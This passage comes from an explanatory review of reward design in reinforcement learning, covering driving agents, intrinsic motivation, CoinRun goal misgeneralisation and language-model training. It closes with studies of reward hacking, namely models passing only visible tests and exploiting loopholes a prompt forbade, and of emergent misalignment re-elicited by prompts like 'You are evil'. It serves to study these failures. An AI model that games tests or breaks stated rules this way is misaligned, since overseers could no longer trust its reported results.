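Cross-entropy separated the two styles less clearly. The researchers did not test the aggressive cross-entropy agents against the timid ones, but applying the same formula to their averages gives t ≈ 3.8 for collisions and only 1.7 for overtaking, 0.8 for leaving the track and −1.1 for finishing place. When the researchers compared the two losses, the only significant difference was that the aggressive Soft-TAC agents left the track more often. The timid Soft-TAC agents were more cautious than the timid cross-entropy agents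 on every measure, but none of these differences was significant after adjustment.

### Penalties that stop mattering

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, two of whom had also worked on the *Pong* experiments, varied penalties directly in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). They trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, in traffic where the same policy drove every moving car. Each car had its own randomly drawn reward weights. This combination of self-play and reward conditioning follows Gigaflow, a large driving system from 2025.

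A car that hits the edge of the road receives

$$R = -C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

where *v* is its speed in metres per second and *C* is a weight drawn between 0 and 1. Cars with low weights went off the road more often, but above about 0.25 the weight made no further difference. A car with a weight of 0.3 was as careful about the road edge as one with 0.9, much as in the threshold example, where the penalty stops mattering once the safe path is best. Sisask and colleagues suggest that there is little to gain from hitting the edge unless the penalty is very small. At 10 metres per second, a weight of 0.25 gives a penalty of 0.5, which cancels the reward for reaching two points on the route.

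At weights of 0.5 and above, hitting the edge also ended the car's run, so it received no later rewards. This change could have confounded the comparison, but the rate of going off the road did not visibly change at 0.5.

Whether two cars collided depended on both drivers. Pairs in which both drivers had collision weights below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but accounted for 8 per cent of collisions. In 49 per cent of collisions, one of the cars had a weight below 0.1, although fewer than a fifth of pairs included such a car. When one driver had a low weight, the other driver's weight made little difference. A count of collisions is therefore a poor measure of one driver's caution unless the surrounding traffic stays the same.

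Lane position responded more gradually. One reward term gave each car a preferred position up to 0.3 metres either side of the lane centre, and the cars stayed close to it except near the right-hand limit, where the road edge probably interfered. The reward specified a target, as it did for the coin-collecting agents that matched target styles, and different targets produced different behaviour across most of the range.

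All these results come from the last tenth of one training run. They show that one policy responded to its reward weights, but another run might level off at a different value.

Even the largest penalties did not guarantee caution. For tests on existing driving benchmarks, Sisask and colleagues set the weights to their maximum. In training, the penalty for running a red light applied only when the car crossed a line across the lane entering the junction, and the policy had learned to avoid this line by driving through the oncoming lane. They found this manoeuvre in about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. A larger penalty would not have prevented it, because the car never triggered the penalty.

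### Other drivers in aggressive and cautious traffic

Driving styles can also differ in how they affect other road users. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests driving programs in different kinds of traffic. The researchers trained one reward-conditioned policy and fixed its reward weights to create aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. These drivers account for four of the benchmark's ten settings.

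| | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed allowed on arrival (m/s) | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Collision weight | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight for leaving the road | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Weight for abrupt movement | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The researchers first tested each driving style in one car among rule-based traffic. The aggressive driver collided most, moved most abruptly and reached its destination most often. The cautious driver reached its destination least often and collided slightly more than the normal one. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can cause unsafe encounters. The reward weights also help explain the result, because the cautious driver has the same collision weight as the normal one. "Cautious" here means driving more slowly and smoothly and keeping closer to the lane.

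They then tested other driving programs in traffic of each style, using 1,000 difficult situations from recordings of real roads. Each cell lists the results in aggressive, normal and cautious traffic, in that order.

| Program under test | Collisions it caused (%) | Destination reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner | 0.6 / 0.7 / 1.0 | 35 / 30 / 17 |
| Self-play policy | 0.9 / 3.4 / 5.9 | 96 / 89 / 76 |
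| Imitation of human drivers | 1.7 / 6.5 / 15.3 | 43 / 41 / 26 |
| Hybrid of the first two | 0.2 / 1.1 / 1.7 | 82 / 81 / 67 |

All four programs did best in aggressive traffic and worst in cautious traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that cars that keep yielding can block the road. The simulator may add to the effect. It removes cars that crash, leave the road or reach their destination, so aggressive drivers may clear the way sooner.

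No traffic driver's reward depends on whether the car under test reaches its destination, so this outcome is an independent measure of the three styles. The results were consistent across four very different programs, which is good evidence that the weights affected more than the quantities they reward. However, Distelzweig and colleagues trained the reward-conditioned policy only once because repeated training required too many resources. Some drivers also didn't behave as labelled, including a "normal" one that did not complete a left turn.

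Testing a policy in only one kind of traffic can be misleading. The self-play policy in the table caused a collision in 0.5 per cent of situations when copies of itself drove the other cars, 4.0 per cent among rule-based cars, and 21.2 per cent among replayed human drivers, who could not react to it. Longer training did not close the gap between its results among copies of itself and among rule-based cars. Like the negotiators that had trained with an agreeable partner, it had learned to rely on how others behaved.

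### Whether people can recognise an agent's preferences

People watching a few simulated journeys may not notice a difference that appears across thousands. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) asked people to work out what driving agents preferred. They trained three agents on a simulated highway with rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. The agents valued these rewards differently but received the same penalty for crashing. The researchers tried different values until the agents behaved differently, so the difference was part of the design and not a finding.

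Participants in two studies ranked the agents' preferences using two kinds of explanation. A video showed what happened after the agent's chosen action alongside what would have happened after its second choice. A bar chart showed how much reward of each type the agent expected from each action. Participants who saw both explanations identified the preferences better than those who saw only one.

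Ordinary driving can hide these preferences. On an empty road, an agent rewarded most for speed and one rewarded most for keeping to the right-hand lane might both drive fast in that lane. A slow car ahead forces them to choose between speed and lane, and seeing the rejected option shows what the agent gave up. But the bar charts displayed the agent's reward estimates directly, so the benefit of combining the explanations does not establish that people could recognise the preferences from behaviour alone.

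### The same labels with different meanings

Weaker collision penalties were associated with more collisions in *Gran Turismo*, the Tartu study and the traffic benchmark. This agreement is suggestive, but none of the studies replicates another. Muslimani and colleagues counted contacts above a certain speed during a race, Sisask and colleagues looked at which pairs of cars crashed during training, and Distelzweig and colleagues measured how often a car collided in a fixed set of situations. The last two studies also share a simulator, PufferDrive, and reward terms based on Gigaflow's, so they are not fully independent.

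The same collision weight gives different penalties in these two studies. At 10 metres per second, a weight of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.4 in Tartu, where the weight multiplies the whole penalty, and 1.2 in the benchmark, where the speed-dependent part is added separately. The level of 0.25 at which behaviour stopped changing in Tartu therefore cannot be used as a guide for the benchmark.

The results agree less for cautious agents. Timid racing agents collided less than default agents selected in the same way (1.00 against 4.40), while the benchmark's cautious driver collided slightly more than its normal one. Muslimani and colleagues' timid reward functions raised the collision weight from 0.5 to between 2.2 and 4.9, while Distelzweig and colleagues kept it at 3 for both styles.

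## Curiosity and other intrinsic rewards

An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own experience, such as how well it predicted what it would see next. A designer can therefore use the same formula in many environments and check whether it produces the same kind of behaviour in all of them. By contrast, the reward weights that make a driving agent aggressive cannot be reused in a maze, because they apply to speed, collisions and lanes.

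### Formulas for motives

Many intrinsic rewards take their names and ideas from psychology. As *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne described curiosity as a drive triggered by novelty, surprise, complexity and incongruity. A simple curiosity reward is the agent's prediction error,

$$r_t = \lVert \hat\varphi_{t+1} - \varphi_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

where φ is a list of numbers summarising what the agent observes after its action, and φ̂ is what its internal model predicted. The reward shrinks as the agent learns to predict its surroundings. A television showing random noise stays unpredictable, though, so a curious agent may never leave it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Information gain, another curiosity reward, should avoid the problem because it measures how much an observation changes the agent's model. The thousandth toss of a coin is as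 hard to predict as the first, but it barely changes an estimate of the odds.

A novelty reward is higher for states the agent has seldom visited:

$$r(s) = -\log \frac{N(s)}{\sum_{\tilde s} N(\tilde s)}$$

N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state *s*, and the sum is its total number of visits to all states. After 100 visits, the agent receives a reward of about 0.7 for a state it has visited 50 times and 4.6 for a state it has visited once.

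Empowerment measures how much control the agent has over what happens next:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{\omega} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

Here *I* is the information that the action *A* gives about the next state S′, and ω is the way of choosing actions that maximises this information. If an agent can turn left, turn right or step forward, and each action always works, it has three distinguishable outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. On ice so slippery that its choice of action has no effect on the next state, its empowerment is zero.

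Studies of empowerment differ in what they measure. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) separates potential empowerment, which depends only on the agent's situation, from effective empowerment, which also depends on how the agent acts. An agent with many options that always takes the same one has high potential empowerment and no effective empowerment.

These formulas are the closest thing in reinforcement learning to rewards named after motives. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, use such formulas to make a psychological theory of motivation more precise. The formulas also don't specify the behaviour a designer expects. The empowerment formula, for example, has no term for standing away from walls, so that behaviour would be an independent measure. The name still describes only the designer's intent, and the agent's behaviour can depart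 far from it, as when an agent gets stuck in front of a noisy television.

*Testing Behavioral Theories of Motivation in Atari Agents*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, would test this approach more directly. The plan is to build several theories from behavioural neuroscience into game-playing agents and compare how the agents explore and respond to cues. The full results were not yet available.

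### Comparing agents in four games

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) carried out an early comparison across three Atari games (*Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*) and a tree-chopping task in *Minecraft*. They recorded everything that seven agents saw and did, then calculated how each agent would have scored on three intrinsic measures. This avoided training a new agent for every intrinsic reward.

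One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and one trained only on the game's own reward. Each of the other four trained with one of two curiosity rewards, either alone or together with the game's reward. The researchers did not run two of the curiosity agents in *Minecraft*, which left 26 pairings of agent and game.

To make the screens countable, they shrank each one to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. Their measure of novelty, input entropy, is high when an agent sees many different screens about equally often. They also calculated information gain and effective empowerment. To measure similarity to human play, they divided the number of distinct screens that both the agent and human players saw by the number that either saw.

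| Correlation with | Similarity to human play | Game's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Game's own reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Matusch and colleagues concluded that intrinsic rewards may be more useful than game rewards for producing agents that play like people. Two of the intrinsic rewards, input entropy and information gain, were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.95. A third, empowerment, correlated less strongly with either, so it seems to measure a different aspect of behaviour.

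Much of the correlation between input entropy and human similarity comes from the agent that did nothing, which saw few screens and resembled people least. With that agent included, the correlations are 0.96 in *Breakout*, 0.89 in *Seaquest* and 0.83 in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Without it, the published values give correlations of about 0.80, 0.62 and 0.05. Among the agents that played *Montezuma's Revenge*, seeing more varied screens had almost no relation to playing like a person.

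The similarity score is also rough. It doesn't account for which actions the players chose. Even the highest score was only 3.5 per cent, partly because each Atari agent played about 400 times as many frames as the people did. In *Minecraft*, the random agent had the highest input entropy, probably because swinging the camera produces many different images.

The effect of a reward on these measures depended on the game. In *Seaquest*, the agent trained only on the game's reward had an empowerment of 0.87, compared with 0.40 for the agents trained only on curiosity. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one of the curiosity agents had the highest empowerment, 0.26, compared with 0.14 for the agent trained on the game's reward. In *Breakout*, both agents trained only on curiosity scored more points per step than the agent trained on the game's reward. Each figure comes from one agent's recorded lifetime,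 so variation between training runs could explain some of these differences.

### Three exploration rewards in small mazes

In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) trained agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, ten times for each combination of reward and map. They mostly chose maps that an agent can learn without an intrinsic reward, to have a baseline for comparison. MiniGrid's own reward comes only when the agent completes the task, and is larger if the agent finishes sooner.

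They added one of three intrinsic rewards. State count rewards novelty with 1/√N, where *N* is the number of visits to a state. Maximum entropy rewards the agent for choosing actions less predictably. The third rewards prediction error, like the curiosity formula above.

The researchers recorded task rewards and the share of the map each agent covered, and drew heatmaps of where trained agents spent their time. They also calculated how far each agent's visits differed from the baseline's:

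$$D = \frac{1}{5000}\sum_{i,j}\left|S_{ij} - S'_{ij}\right|$$

S and S′ are the numbers of steps the two agents spent on the square in column *i* and row *j*, out of 5,000 steps each. The result ranges from 0 for identical visit counts to 2 for agents that never visit the same square. A value of 0.4 means that an agent would have to spend one fifth of its time on different squares to match the baseline.

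The state-count agents explored more early in training and continued to stray from the shortest route later. Among the agents with an intrinsic reward, only they soon concentrated on leaving the starting room in a four-room map. The curiosity agents showed the same tendencies more weakly. The maximum-entropy agents tended to keep to a few well-used squares, even though their reward favours unpredictable actions. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues call these agents risk-averse, but they base this on heatmaps, and the agents faced no danger in these environments.

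Intrinsic rewards helped on some maps but not on others. In DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, the baseline failed to learn in two of ten runs, while agents with a state-count reward learned in all ten. Only these agents learned in the larger version. On the four-room map, most agents with an intrinsic reward earned less than the baseline, probably because they spent time exploring rooms instead of looking for the goal.

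The researchers also trained each agent with a correction called Generalized Reward Matching. Like potential-based shaping, it adjusts the extra reward so that the best policy stays the same. Each cell gives the difference from the baseline, first without the correction and then with it.

| | DoorKey | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State count | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.61 |
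| Maximum entropy | 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.63 |

The correction brought agents closer to the baseline in only five of the twelve cases. The theory concerns only the best policy, so this result doesn't contradict it. The baseline often took inefficient routes, so a corrected agent could move further from it by improving. For state count, the researchers used a smaller reward weight with the correction on two of the maps, which makes those comparisons harder to interpret.

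The table does not compare two baseline agents trained from different seeds, so it cannot show how much of each difference comes from the reward. The largest value, 0.99, is particularly doubtful. On that map, the researchers multiplied the maximum-entropy reward by 0.000001. With six actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the scaled reward could add at most about 0.0002 to the return, while a good solution to the task earns close to 1. Such a small reward might matter before the agent first finds the goal, but variation between runs is at least as likely to explain the difference.

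### Randomness and danger

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, varied the environment more systematically. Their first grid contained walls, lava that ended the episode, and ice that moved the agent unpredictably. A simple agent with a table of states explored this grid for 10,000 steps, in five rounds for each reward.

The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often died, because it kept testing the ice and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment never died and never left its starting place. Under the empowerment formula, it gains nothing by moving from one safe square to another, which helps explain why it stayed. On ordinary floor, turning left, turning right and stepping forward have three different outcomes, even in front of a wall, where stepping forward leaves the agent where it is. An agent rewarded for the sum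 of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and died less often than the agent rewarded for information gain alone.

The researchers then used Dreamer, an agent that learns an internal model from images, in four kinds of grid. Each grid was harmful or harmless, and predictable or random. In the random grids, walls or balls moved unpredictably.

| Reward | Predictable grids | Random grids |
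|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Explored widely | Watched moving objects and stayed near the start |
| Empowerment | Settled in open areas away from walls and lava | Roamed continuously |

The empowerment agent could seem timid in a predictable grid, but the same reward made it restless in a random grid, because standing still no longer kept its surroundings under control. The agent rewarded for information gain changed in the opposite direction. Neither timidity nor restlessness can define the motive on its own, so comparing "curious" and "competence-seeking" agents could give opposite results in different environments.

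The Dreamer agent's reward approximated information gain as the difference between its model's prediction before an observation and its estimate afterwards. When a wall moves at random, that difference stays large however much the agent has learned, so the agent followed its reward and kept watching. The approximation caused this noisy-TV problem, since information gain itself should not have had this effect.

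The novelty agent saw and did less than the others for a related reason. Dreamer's internal description of a scene kept changing slightly, so familiar places continued to count as new. Anyone designing a novelty reward for such an agent has to consider what the agent treats as a state, as well as the reward formula.

Mantiuk and colleagues also tested the trained agents on a task reward in new grids. Novelty and information gain worked better in predictable grids, while empowerment worked better in random ones. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes a similar contrast. A reward for avoiding surprise suits an agent that has to catch randomly moving butterflies, but in a static maze the agent can satisfy it by doing nothing. A prediction-error reward makes an agent chase the butterflies' random movements.

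In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in simulated body movement, robot manipulation and a survival game. Curiosity rewards did best overall, but the best reward depended on the environment, and many rewards that beat random exploration in body-movement tasks gave no benefit in the survival game. The researchers measured how useful the agents' experience was for later tasks, not the style of the agents' behaviour.

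### Needs that an agent can reset

Animals also have needs that grow until they satisfy them, such as hunger. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gave MiniGrid agents four artificial needs: to see a new view, pick something up, drop it, and open or close a door or box. Each need *h* runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. The reward is the fall in a weighted total,

$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2 \qquad\qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$$

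Metoyer used two automated search methods to choose the weights and how quickly each need falls and grows back. Each method tried 120 combinations of these values and selected the one whose agents learned two training tasks best. One method drew combinations at random, while the other, CMA-ES, concentrated on combinations similar to those that had already done well.

For the final test, Metoyer trained 20 new agents with each reward on each task, including KeyCorridor, which neither search had used. The table gives the average success rate over all of training and, in brackets, how many of the 20 agents had learned the task reliably by the end.

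| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 (8) | 0.00 (0) | 0.00 (0) |
| Novelty | 0.60 (17) | 0.01 (0) | 0.06 (0) |
| Selected by random search | 0.87 (20) | 0.29 (3) | 0.30 (0) |
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.84 (20) | 0.35 (8) | 0.46 (4) |
| Designed by hand | 0.90 (20) | 0.07 (1) | 0.77 (20) |

The CMA-ES reward helped significantly on the new task, although only four of its agents learned it reliably. It rewards the first pickup, drop and door or box movement of each episode, and Metoyer suggests that this suits tasks in which an agent needs a key and then a door. The hand-designed reward did better on KeyCorridor, where it counted only picking up the key and opening the locked door. It did much worse on UnlockPickup, where it counted any pickup and any door movement. The good result on KeyCorridor was therefore partly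 due to the designer's knowledge of the task, though this reward also let the need to open the door grow back.

Metoyer then retrained agents with the CMA-ES reward on DoorKey and gave them an action that set all their needs to zero. With 20 seeds per condition, the average success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.14, and the number of agents that learned the task reliably fell from 20 to 4. These agents also did worse than agents with no intrinsic reward.

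The reward did not require these agents to choose between satisfying their needs and doing the task, so their behaviour does not show that they preferred the former. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate values cancel, so the total intrinsic reward over an episode cannot exceed 0.64. Pressing reset on the first step earns the full 0.64. An agent that pressed it once and then solved a typical layout in 17 steps would earn about 0.98 more from the task.

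The agents also do not seem to have fixated on the reset action. In the last tenth of training they used it on 7.9 per cent of steps, less than the 14.3 per cent expected from choosing among seven actions at random. Their choices in general were still close to random, and the reset seems to have prevented them from learning the task.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, an earlier study of a hand-designed reward, Metoyer (2026) found the same failure in 78 of 80 runs with a reset action and 9 of 80 without one. On 200 sampled layouts, solving the task always gave a higher return than the best possible return for not solving it, so a designer who looked only at the best policy would not have predicted any of these failures. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, the agents learned the task in every run.

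### Caution in mice and machines

Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, looked for a motive that designers might expect an ordinary reward to produce on its own. They compared eight mice with simulated agents in an arena with obstacles and a robot predator. The thirsty mice could reach water, but the robot blew air at them if it caught them. Each simulated agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each capture.

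Mice reached the goal without capture in 86 per cent of runs and agents in about 80 per cent, but their routes were very different. About 70 per cent of the mice's paths followed the walls, and none of the agents' did. Mice visited 77 per cent of the arena and agents 21 per cent. The mice often waited near the entrance when they could not see the robot, but the agents went straight in.

The reward explains much of what Han and colleagues describe as the agents' lack of an instinct for self-preservation. Standard agents finished in about 7 steps, compared with about 14 for mice. At a discount factor of 0.99, finishing 7 steps earlier adds roughly 0.06 to the return, which would justify accepting about 6 percentage points of extra risk of a −1 penalty. The researchers made the penalty and the reward equal in size because a puff of air and a drink of water are both mild, but a mouse may not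 weigh them equally.

The researchers first multiplied the penalties for capture by 200 when the agent learned from stored experiences. With penalties that large, saving 7 steps would justify only about 0.03 percentage points of extra capture risk. The agents took more varied routes and followed the walls more but, unlike the mice, they still did not wait at the entrance.

Next, the researchers added an intrinsic reward for avoiding surprise. The agents still did not wait, and the new reward seemed to cancel some of the effect of the larger penalties. The researchers suggest that it penalised every unexpected change, including an escape from danger to safety. However, their printed formula would reward unlikely states, so it is hard to draw conclusions from this result about avoiding surprise in general.

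The agents began to wait when the researchers dropped this reward, kept the larger penalties and changed the value that the agent learns to predict for each action:

$$r_t + \gamma\left[\,Q(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1})) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_a\,Q(s_{t+1}, a)\right]$$

Q is the agent's estimate of the return from an action, and the last term subtracts value when these estimates vary widely between actions. They vary most when the predator appears or approaches, because some moves are then much worse than others. The number α sets how strongly the agent avoids these situations.

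| | Standard agent | Changed agent | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with waiting near the start | 0% | 32.4% | 27.7% |
| Average steps per run | 7.09 | 13.89 | 14.04 |
| Overlap with places mice visited | 20.9% | 86.1% | 100% |

The changed agent's waiting is good evidence of caution, since neither the larger penalties nor the new formula rewards standing still. But Han and colleagues used this arena to develop the changes, with the aim of making agents more like these mice, so the close match doesn't show that the same settings would work elsewhere. The overlap also doesn't account for how often an agent visited each place, and the changed agent still used the centre of the arena more than the mice did. High values of α made agents too cautious, and low values sometimes made them reckless.

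The researchers kept the environment's reward at +1 and −1 but changed how the agent learned from it. Two agents with the same stated reward function can therefore differ in caution as much as agents with different reward functions.

ChatGPT-4, a language model, also controlled the simulated mouse in a smaller number of trials. It wrote that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal", but it entered the arena as directly as the standard agent did.

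## CoinRun and language models: one reward, several possible goals

The agents in the mouse arena had the same stated reward but behaved differently. Agents can also behave alike throughout training while learning to pursue different goals, and the difference shows only when the environment changes. The best-known demonstration, from 2021, uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs right, past monsters and other obstacles, to reach a coin.

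### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it was the only way to earn reward. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

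This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the rewarded one only during training. In a failure of capability, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. The reward function was correct, because it rewarded only getting the coin. As in the five-cell corridor, pursuing either goal earned the same reward on every training level.

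Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agents were heading for the end wall or simply moving right. They made the wall passable, and the agents went through and kept going all 114 times they reached it. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The same network had therefore learned two substitutes for the coin, moving right in its actions and nearness to the wall in its reward estimates.

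This kind of failure may not show up in the number of coins an agent collects. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the training and tested the resulting agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Untrained, moves right at random angles | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| Trained further on two possible rewards, averaged | 65.4% |
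| Trained further on a reward for the coin | 71.7% |

Moving right collects almost as many coins as the standard agent did, because many of them lie on the way, so the agent's score is weak evidence of partial success. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.6-point difference may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The last two agents used the researchers' proprietary method, which inferred one possible reward for the coin and another for the right-hand end. Even the agent that then trained only for the coin missed it in more than a quarter of levels, so seeking the coin scores only about 16 points higher than ignoring it on this measure.

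Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing so more often reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. More variation was needed in a maze, where a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

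The reward may also fail to determine which goal is correct. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward is equally consistent with preferring yellow things and preferring lines, so only the designer's intent could make either preference a mistake.

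### How rare the revealing levels can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how many training levels have to separate the intended goal from a substitute, or proxy. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the levels. A policy that follows the proxy does as well as possible in all the other levels and loses at most 1 in each of these. Its average return *V* therefore falls short of the best possible return *V\** by no more than α:

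$$V^* - V_{\text{proxy}} \le (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 = \alpha$$

If the goals differ in 1 per cent of levels, an agent that ignores the intended goal loses at most 0.01 in return. Training that ends within 0.01 of the best return could produce that agent. The result shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible in such cases, but not that it will occur.

If two reward functions favour different behaviour in only 1 per cent of training levels, a policy that is optimal for one is almost optimal for the other. Training on each could then produce the same policy, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the choice of reward never matters.

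Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ordinary training in three grid worlds. In two of them, agents pursued the proxy until it differed from the intended goal in about 10 per cent of training levels. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough to stop them from pursuing the proxy. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

The researchers also tried choosing levels by regret, which is how far an agent's return falls short of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is not, so a program that selects for high regret will keep choosing levels where the cheese is elsewhere. With this method, agents in the cheese-in-the-corner maze learned the intended goal when only 1 per cent of the original levels distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. The strongest version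 worked in all three environments at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

That version calculated the best possible return exactly, which is rarely feasible outside small grids. One of the methods did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that return in an environment with keys and chests. The approach also relies on the reward being correct in the rare levels, which a designer is least likely to have thought about.

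### The same answers under different prompts

The prompt that accompanies a training example can also affect what a language model learns from it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming answers that passed the one test shown in the prompt but failed other tests. This is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They used the same answers in two versions of the training, one with ordinary prompts and one with prompts that explicitly asked for code that would pass only the visible test.

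When tested with ordinary prompts, the model that had received the explicit request hacked less often and solved more problems. The results are averages over five training runs. With two of the four requests tested, the trained model solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training answer was a hack. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

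Wichers and colleagues suggest that a model learns less of a bad habit when training prompts ask for it, because the model does not learn to show the habit unasked. If so, the prompts that bring out the habit most strongly before training should protect best against it. The table gives the correlation between these two effects.

| Training data | Unwanted habit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Programming answers | Passing only the visible test | 0.57 |
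| Restaurant reviews | Scoring a review higher if it mentions ambiance | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic problems | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Replies in online debates | Harassing language | 0.69 |

The programming figure comes from Mixtral. On another model, Qwen 2, none of the requests brought out hacking before training, yet they still protected against it, so the explanation is at best incomplete. The method is also sensitive to wording. In the arithmetic task, changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" in one request made it much less effective.

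These experiments had no reward function, because the models learned by imitating fixed answers. They show that the same training answers can lead to different behaviour under different prompts. Wichers and colleagues left to later work the question of whether this also holds for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for them.

Inoculation also doesn't remove the learned behaviour. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), studied models trained on insecure code. Such training can lead to misconduct well beyond programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training prompts described the models as malicious. Without such a prompt, the trained models rarely misbehaved, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct back. A prompt about writing code also brought it back to some degree,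 even when it described the model as writing secure code.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports numerical results for a related method, in which an invented word in the training prompts marks the environment as a kind of quarantine.

| Cue in the test prompt | Misalignment on tests like the training | On other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 0.38 | 0.27 |
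| Simulation | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Negating the training prompt often still produced misconduct, though the amount varied widely between seeds. The models seem to have linked the behaviour to the cue more than to its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined the internal states of models of two sizes. The prompts that brought a behaviour back most strongly also produced states closest to those of the original training context. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording did. The evidence is a correlation for two behaviours, so it doesn't show that the internal states cause the behaviour.

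An inoculated model and a model that never saw the bad examples could therefore behave much the same under an ordinary prompt but very differently under another. A researcher who tested only the ordinary prompt would conclude that both had learned the same thing.

### From reward hacking to wider misconduct

To study how reward hacking spreads, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce an experiment by the AI company Anthropic using openly available models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they describe using reinforcement learning to reward four models for passing programming tests in an environment with three deliberate loopholes. Some models received a prompt that described the loopholes and prohibited their use. Others had first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents that described the loopholes.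 The researchers also mistakenly ran a third condition, in which models received both the documents and the prompt.

The reward was the same in every condition. With the documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to exploit the loopholes, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. When the prompt also described the loopholes, all four models learned to exploit them, even though the prompt forbade it.

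The researchers then gave the models six tests of wider misconduct. Each cell in the table lists the results for two seeds, except where only one is available.

| | Average over six tests | "Frame Colleague" test |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents only | 12.8% / 10.0% | 65% / 39% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompt | 10.1% / 14.8% | 44% / 71% |
| Olmo 32B, documents only | 6.3% / 5.7% | 25% / 15% |
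| Olmo 32B, documents and prompt | 5.6% | 16% |

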